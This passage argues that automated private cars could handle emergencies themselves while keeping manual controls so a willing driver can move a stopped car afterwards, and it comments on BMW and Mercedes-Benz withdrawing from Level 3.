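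Much of the disagreement comes from treating an emergency takeover and moving a stopped car as the same job. Drivers are bad at taking over at 60 km/h with 100 metres to go, but most are good at moving a stopped car out of a blocked lane, because they have a minute to look around. A private car could therefore handle the emergency itself and keep its steering wheel and pedals so that a willing driver can help afterwards. Passengers who can't drive or have been drinking couldn't do this, so the car would still need remote assistance and a recovery service.

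BMW and Mercedes-Benz have withdrawn from Level 3, so buyers currently have few chances to choose it. Because the companies withdrew mainly for commercial reasons, their decision is weak evidence about whether a driver is a safe fallback.
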